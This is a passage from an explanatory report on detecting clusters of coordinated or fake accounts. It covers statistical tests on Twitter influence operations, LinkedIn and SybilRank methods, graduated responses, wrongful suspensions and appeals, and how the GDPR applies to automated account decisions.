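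Outperforming shuffled data is still a weak test. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä (2026), in *Statistical Detectability of Coordination*, studied the same 26 Twitter operations as the 2025 comparison. They built 199 graphs from seven kinds of action, such as reposting a post or using a hashtag, and from all the actions combined. They weighted each link by how surprising the timing of two accounts' shared actions was, and randomised the times in four ways to decide what counted as surprising. They then used a spectral method to look for a group with unusually strong links, giving it the number of labelled accounts to find.

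| Random times drawn from | Graphs with a significantly strong group | Graphs where the group found beat a random choice | Median F1, single kinds of action |
|---|---|---|---|
| The whole period of the data | 93% | 67% | 0.36 |
| Each account's active period | 96% | 73% | 0.40 |
| Each account's usual hours, on the same date | 94% | 56% | 0.24 |
| The times when anyone acted on the same item | 93% | 46% | 0.18 |

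F1 here scores whether each account belongs to the operation, not whether pairs of accounts belong together. The second column shows whether the real graph stands out from versions with shuffled link weights. It almost always did, but in a quarter to a half of the graphs, the detected group was no better than a random choice of accounts. In the graphs that combined all the actions, median precision was 4 to 22%, so most accounts in a typical group were ordinary users. People who share interests or react to the same news also form strong groups, and shuffling the weights destroys those groups too.

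The simplest randomisation methods gave the best F1, even though they treat ordinary daily habits as suspicious. Iannucci, Matakos and Kivelä suspect that the labels are biased, because Twitter may have caught only operations that made little effort to hide their timing. The choice of ordinary accounts may also have helped these methods, since the dataset includes at most 100 posts from each account on the relevant dates.

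Real accounts can provide a more demanding comparison than shuffled ones. An earlier study concluded that 13 governments were coordinating their influence operations with one another. *Beyond Interaction Patterns* (Pantè, Axelrod and colleagues, 2025) tested this conclusion by comparing the operations' accounts with ordinary users who had discussed the same topics at the same time. None of its 197 tests on pairs of states found a significant link. For example, accounts from the Egyptian and Emirati operations had seemed to retweet Qatari ones suspiciously often, but the p-value was 0.49. The governments could still have cooperated in ways that these tests missed, because the ordinary users were found by searching for shared hashtags, which may have made the comparison too broad or too narrow.

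## From a cluster to a campaign and a decision

Even a cluster that passes these checks shows only that its accounts share resources. A campaign also needs a shared purpose that breaks the service's rules. Suppose twelve accounts have all used the same device fingerprint and the same IP address, and no other account has used either. At least four different situations could produce this graph:

- One operator runs all twelve accounts from one computer.
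- Twelve people at a company or university use identical laptops behind one router.
- A reseller relays the requests of unrelated customers through one server.
- Someone has hacked twelve people's accounts and logs in to them all from one machine.

The graph is the same in every case, so no clustering algorithm can tell the cases apart. Investigators need to know where the accounts came from and what they do.

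### Telling similar clusters apart

Here is what an investigator would typically expect to find, although there are many exceptions:

| | Registration and age | Timing | Content |
|---|---|---|---|
| One operator | batches of new accounts with similar details | accounts start and stop together, or take turns | the same narrow task in every account |
| Company or university | spread over months, or all on the day people got access | working hours, each person at their own pace | varied tasks, some on shared projects |
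| Reseller | batches of new accounts | day and night, following customers' demand | unrelated subjects and languages within one account |
| Hacked accounts | different dates and places, with long separate histories | a sudden burst of new activity | a sharp break from the owner's earlier use |

No single column is enough to identify a campaign. A company that buys twelve subscriptions may register them within minutes, just as a campaign operator would. An operator can also buy accounts several years old, and the change in behaviour then looks like a break-in. But the owner of a hacked account often keeps using it from the old device, while someone who has sold an account usually stops using it.

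Resellers are the hardest case. A reseller operates its accounts, so their cards and registration dates look just like those of any other operator's accounts. A reseller can be recognized by the variety of requests within each account, such as a tax question in Portuguese followed by a request in Korean for help with a game.

Even then, the investigator has to find out which customers are doing what. In the proxy network that mixed distillation with ordinary requests, the distillation campaign was a set of requests rather than a set of accounts. A service can look for it by clustering requests by template and timing. If the service forbids resale, it can close the accounts for that alone, but it shouldn't record every customer of the reseller as part of the distillation campaign.

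Changes over time can also show that accounts share a purpose. Anthropic observed that when it released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to that model within 24 hours. Many ordinary customers try a new model on the first day, so the switch is weak evidence unless the accounts also keep sending the same narrow tasks. Anthropic also compared the campaign's timing with MiniMax's public product roadmap. A match with the roadmap is stronger evidence, because accounts that merely shared an office would have no reason to follow another company's release schedule.

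### Scoring whole clusters at LinkedIn

A large service has too many clusters to investigate each one by hand, so it needs a score to rank the most likely campaigns first. According to @Scale's *Finding Clusters of Fake Accounts at Scale* (2016), a conference talk summary, LinkedIn first groups accounts that share one or more characteristics, then scores each cluster to classify it as benign or malicious.

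*Detecting Clusters of Fake Accounts in Online Social Networks* (Xiao, Freeman and Hwa, 2015) tested this on LinkedIn accounts grouped by registration IP address and registration date. An account has only one of each, so it belongs to exactly one group and chains can't form. A busy address can still put hundreds of strangers in the same group.

The system converts each cluster into a list of numbers, or features. *The Looming Threat of Fake and LLM-generated LinkedIn Profiles* (2023) describes features that cover basic distributions, patterns and frequencies. A standard classifier, such as logistic regression or a random forest, then estimates how likely the cluster is to be fake. Most of the important features come from text that users typed, such as names, email addresses, and companies or universities.

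Pattern features compare the accounts in a cluster with one another. For example, eleven of a cluster's twelve email addresses might consist of a first name and four digits. One such address is unremarkable, but twelve strangers would rarely choose such similar addresses. Colleagues might well have matching addresses, though, because many employers use the format firstname.lastname.

Frequency features compare the cluster with LinkedIn's whole user base, for example by checking whether all the names are rare. Twelve colleagues normally have a mixture of common and rare names, while an operator who generates names at random may produce twelve rare ones. The check could wrongly flag a group of foreign students whose names are rare on LinkedIn.

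Xiao and colleagues measured the model by its AUC, the chance that it scores a random malicious cluster above a random legitimate one. The AUC was 0.98 on clusters held back from training and 0.95 on out-of-sample data. By publication, the live system had found more than 250,000 fake accounts.

As with WeChat's Ianus, most flagged clusters could still be legitimate on a service where malicious ones are rare. The model also classifies each cluster as a whole. If an operator registers three accounts at a library on the same day that nine students register theirs, the service will either miss the operator's accounts or treat the students' accounts the same way.

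Operators have also become better at writing believable text. An operator can now ask a language model for twelve ordinary names and twelve email addresses with different structures, which would defeat some of the 2015 features. Timing and payment are harder to disguise this way.

### Expanding from a known account

Investigators can start with one account they have already confirmed as abusive, instead of scoring every cluster. They look at the accounts that share an attribute with it, then at the accounts that share an attribute with those. Suspicion should weaken with each step because any link might be wrong.

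One way to do this is to multiply the probabilities of the links along the best path. In the section on rarity weights, a shared card and hash gave odds of about 200 to 1 that two accounts had the same operator, while the gateway alone gave odds of about 2,000 to 1 against. If investigators have confirmed account A, the same assumptions give these results:

| Account | Best path from A | Chance of the same operator |
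|---|---|---|
| B or C | card c1 and hash h1 | 99.5% |
| D | through B, then fingerprint f1 and hash h1 | 99% |
| E, H or another gateway user | through D, then gateway g1 | 1 in 2,000 |
| F | through E, then card c2 and hash h2 | 1 in 2,000 |
| G | through E, then hash h2 | 1 in 14,000 |

The figure for D is slightly too high because hash h1 is counted in both steps. The method still separates D from H, whereas Blumenfeld's rule of labelling a whole component would give them the same label.

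A random walk also weakens suspicion with distance. The walker starts at A and follows a random edge from each node. Account D has three edges and the gateway has 1,000, so a walker at D has a 1/3 × 1/1,000 chance of reaching H through the gateway in the next two steps. Each customer receives less suspicion as more customers use the gateway.

*Aiding the Detection of Fake Accounts in Large Scale Social Online Services* describes SybilRank, a system that Cao, Sirivianos and colleagues tested at the social network Tuenti. SybilRank uses short random walks to spread trust along friendships from accounts known to be real, so accounts that receive little trust are probably fake. About 90% of the 200,000 accounts it ranked most suspicious warranted suspension, compared with about 5% of the accounts Tuenti inspected after user reports. The method works if real people seldom befriend fake accounts.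 Attribute graphs lack this protection, because customers don't choose who else uses their IP address.

Expansion would be most useful for new accounts, which have little history of their own. Facebook had reliable labels for most of its active users by 2020, but *Friend or Faux* (2020) notes that these typically existed only for people who had been active for at least several weeks. A replacement account could have served its purpose by then.

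### Following a campaign over time

Clustering algorithms number their clusters arbitrarily, so cluster 17 on Monday may be unrelated to cluster 17 on Tuesday. To follow a campaign, the service has to match new clusters to old ones by the accounts they share.

Suppose the service bans A and B, and their operator opens accounts I, J and K with card c1. If the service deletes banned accounts from the graph, the new cluster is C, D, I, J and K. The old and new clusters have seven accounts between them and share two, so their Jaccard similarity is 2/7, or 0.29. If the banned accounts stay in the graph, the similarity is 4/7, or 0.57. Deleting banned accounts can therefore cause the service to lose track of a campaign after banning some of its accounts.

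Jaccard similarity also falls when a campaign grows. If a cluster of four becomes a cluster of 40 that includes the original four, the similarity is only 0.1. It is better to record two figures, the share of the old cluster's accounts that are in the new one and the share of the new cluster's accounts that came from the old one. Then the service can apply a few rules:

- If most of an old cluster's accounts are in one new cluster, the campaign continues there.
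- If two old clusters both have most of their accounts in the same new cluster, the service records a merge.
- If an old cluster's accounts are now in several new clusters, the service records a split and notes where each part came from.

When the gateway enters the running example, clusters A to D and E to G both move entirely into the cluster of 1,005, which counts as a merge under the rules above. But A to D make up only 0.4% of the new cluster, which strongly suggests that something has gone wrong. If the campaign's label passed automatically to the whole cluster, 998 innocent customers would inherit it. The service should attach the label only to accounts that investigators have reviewed. It should also store the date of the merge and the value that caused it, so that it can undo the merge.

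Matching by accounts fails if the operator abandons all of them and starts again with new cards and devices. Investigators can then compare the prompts, timing and targets of the old and new accounts. This may support a judgment that the operator is the same, but the service should record it as a judgment, not a match.

### Matching the response to the evidence

A cluster score describes a group, but a ban affects one customer. The response should therefore depend on the evidence about that customer's account. A service might use a scale like this:

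| Evidence about the account | Response |
|---|---|
| It shares only a common value, such as the gateway | none |
| It shares one rare value with a confirmed account | monitoring |
| It shares several independent values, or behaves like the confirmed accounts | identity check or rate limit |
| It breaks the rules itself, or its links are nearly certain and investigators have ruled out innocent explanations | ban |
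| It shows signs of a break-in | lock the account and return it to its owner |

Suppose investigators have confirmed E. Account G shares only a content hash with E, which gives odds of about 1 to 6 that they have the same operator. At those odds, G falls in the scale's monitoring range, although we know that G belongs to E's operator. Monitoring lets G keep operating for a while, but G may later use a card or device that shows whether the operator is the same. Banning accounts at those odds would mean banning an innocent customer about six times out of seven.

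A rate limit is useful when an account's volume is the problem. A limit of 200 requests a day would have cut the output of Alibaba's accounts by about three quarters, but it wouldn't have affected Moonshot's low-volume ones.

An identity check can separate a company's staff from one person with twelve accounts. Diffchecker's *April 13 -> June 21 Anthropic ID Verification Updates* (2026), a comparison of two versions of Anthropic's help page, describes a check that requires a government photo ID and sometimes a live selfie, and usually takes under five minutes. In its February statement on distillation, Anthropic reported stricter verification for educational accounts, security research programmes and start-ups, the routes people most often exploited to set up fraudulent accounts. But an operator can pay other people to pass the check, and the owner of a hacked account can pass it while the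 hacker still has the password.

OpenAI's and Anthropic's published rules contain similar steps. OpenAI may send a warning, suspend an account temporarily or close it permanently, and it treats a suspected break-in as a separate security matter. Anthropic also sends warnings, and those to API customers depend on violations across their entire account. Neither company's help page lists a connection to a banned account as a reason for a ban, but an investigator could still use such a connection to decide which accounts to examine.

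### Whether to ban a whole cluster

The main reason to ban every account in a cluster at once is speed. If reviewers can confirm 50 accounts a day and the operator can open 50 a day, a campaign of 300 accounts will never shrink. Banning accounts one by one also lets the operator compare the surviving accounts with the banned ones and work out which shared value led to the bans.

Banning a cluster doesn't necessarily end the campaign. Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second pool after losing nearly 5,000 accounts. If 5% of a cluster that size were innocent customers, the service would ban about 250 of them and might interrupt the campaign only briefly.

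Guilt by association is objectionable even when mistakes are rare. Customers who obey the rules still can't control who else uses their mobile gateway or pastes in the same prompt, so a ban for such a link punishes them for something they couldn't avoid. They also can't correct the mistake if they don't know what the link was. People in countries where many customers share each IP address would face a higher risk of a mistaken ban every time the service ran the algorithm.

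A service can get much of the speed without banning everyone. It can briefly limit or pause the whole cluster, ban the accounts with enough individual evidence against them, and review the rest before the pause ends. An innocent customer still loses some access, but a pause of a few hours is much easier to undo than a deleted account. This works only if the service has enough reviewers to keep the pause short.

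### Wrongful suspensions and appeals

In April 2026, Anthropic suspended more than 60 accounts belonging to Belo, an Argentine financial technology company. According to NDTV's *Anthropic's Claude Shut Down Firm Without Explanation, Claims CTO And Issues Warning*, Anthropic wrote that its automated systems had detected many signals of violations and that its team had reviewed them. Anthropic didn't say which rule Belo had broken.

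Belo's chief technology officer, Pato Molina, complained on X that Anthropic had suspended the company's accounts. More than 15 hours later, he announced that Anthropic had restored access, according to Mint's *Fintech CTO slams Anthropic over mass Claude suspensions*. Molina called the suspension a false positive, and Anthropic apologised after investigating the appeal. The accounts openly belonged to one company, so this was probably not a mistake about who controlled them. The case still shows that an error about a group can stop everyone's work at once, and that human review doesn't always prevent such errors.

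In October 2026, Russian passport holders, including a paying subscriber in New Zealand, reported suspensions after identity checks, according to Tech Times UK's *Some Claude Users Face ID Checks and Selfie Scans* (2026). Anthropic had not confirmed that nationality was the reason. Whatever the cause, customers may reasonably be wary of an identity check if they think it could lead to a ban.

Anthropic's totals give some idea of how often it reverses its decisions:

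| Period | Bans | Appeals | Overturned | Share of appeals that succeeded |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| July to December 2025 | 1.45 million | 52,000 | 1,700 | 3.3% |
| January to June 2026 | 11.4 million | 398,000 | 42,000 | 10.6% |

The 2026 figures come from Anthropic's *Transparency Hub* (2026), and *Anthropic bans can hit teams, APIs and billing separately* repeats the company's earlier figures. Between the two periods, bans rose about eightfold and reversals about 25-fold. We can't calculate the rate of wrongful bans from these numbers, because only 3 to 4% of banned accounts appealed in each period. Some wrongly banned people don't appeal, and some operators do appeal in the hope that a correct ban will be reversed. The totals also cover bans for every reason, so we can't tell how many involved linked accounts.

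To appeal an Anthropic ban, a customer has to log in with the banned account and fill out a form. When Anthropic pauses an organisation, a member whose own account is in good standing can ask for a review of the pause, so the company distinguishes between a problem with a group and a problem with one of its members. OpenAI puts an appeal link in its notices and asks customers to include the dates of any suspected break-in, which would help a reviewer recognise a hacked account.

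When an appeal succeeds, the service should also recheck the link that joined the account to its cluster. If a payment card shared by an office led to one wrongful ban, it may have led to others, and most of those customers probably won't appeal.

The EU's Digital Services Act requires online platforms to let users appeal suspensions, and platforms may not decide these appeals by automated means alone. But according to Anthropic's *EU Digital Services Act Transparency Report* (2026), only some aspects of Claude.ai fall under the Act.

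### Personal data and automated decisions

The service has to keep records on all 10,000 accounts to find the seven linked ones in the running example, because it can't know in advance whose card or device will matter. Almost all of the account holders are innocent. In the European Union, the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers such records even if the service stores hashes instead of card numbers, as long as it can still connect the hashes to a customer.

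The GDPR allows companies to process personal data for purposes such as preventing fraud, as The Paypers' *EU Council backs GDPR change on AI data use* (2026) mentions, and Anthropic's *Privacy Policy* lists preventing fraud and abuse among its reasons for processing data. A company may collect only the data it needs for its purpose and must delete it when the need ends, but the GDPR sets no fixed period. A home IP address may change within a day while a card lasts for years, so keeping both for the same length of time would be hard to justify.

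Anthropic's *How long do you store my data?* limits storage for its consumer products to two years for chats that its systems flag as violations and seven years for the safety scores. Anthropic normally deletes other chats within 30 days of the user deleting them, but may keep any chat longer if needed to combat violations. If it kept a flagged chat and its score for the full periods, the score would outlast the chat by five years. During that time, a reviewer could see that the system had flagged the customer but could no longer check whether it had been right.

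The GDPR also regulates profiling, the use of automated processing to evaluate a person, for example by predicting their behaviour or reliability. Scoring a customer's account for likely abuse would usually count as profiling. Article 22 generally bars a company from making a decision about someone by automated means alone, including profiling, if the decision has legal or similarly significant effects. Losing a free chatbot account might not be significant enough, but losing a tool that someone needs for their job could be.

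Exceptions apply if the decision is necessary for a contract, a law authorises it, or the person has explicitly consented. A company that relies on the contract or consent exception must at least let the person ask for human intervention, give their side and contest the decision.

A service can't avoid Article 22 of the GDPR by adding a reviewer who approves every high-scoring cluster without looking at it. In 2023, the EU's Court of Justice ruled in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if a lender relies heavily on it. The same reasoning could apply to a cluster score that in practice determines who gets banned. A reviewer needs enough time, authority and information about each account to reject the result.

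These rules may change. The European Commission proposed easing the ban on automated decisions. Both AK Europa (2026), the Brussels office of Austria's Chamber of Labour, and the digital rights network EDRi (2026) criticised the proposal. An early compromise text in the Council, which represents the member states, appeared to drop the change, according to EDRi's *Assessment of the first draft* (2026).

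The Council agreed its negotiating position in October 2026. Society for Computers & Law's *EU Council backs simpler data protection, cookie and cyber reporting rules* (2026) reports that the position keeps the current definition of personal data and adds a provision on pseudonymised data. Critics cited by The Paypers argue that user IDs and IP addresses would often fall outside the GDPR as a result. If they are right, much of an account-attribute graph could lose its protection. The Brussels Times' *New EU data rules promise simpler compliance but raise privacy concerns* explains that talks with the European Parliament will begin only once Parliament has its own position. The existing rules therefore still apply.
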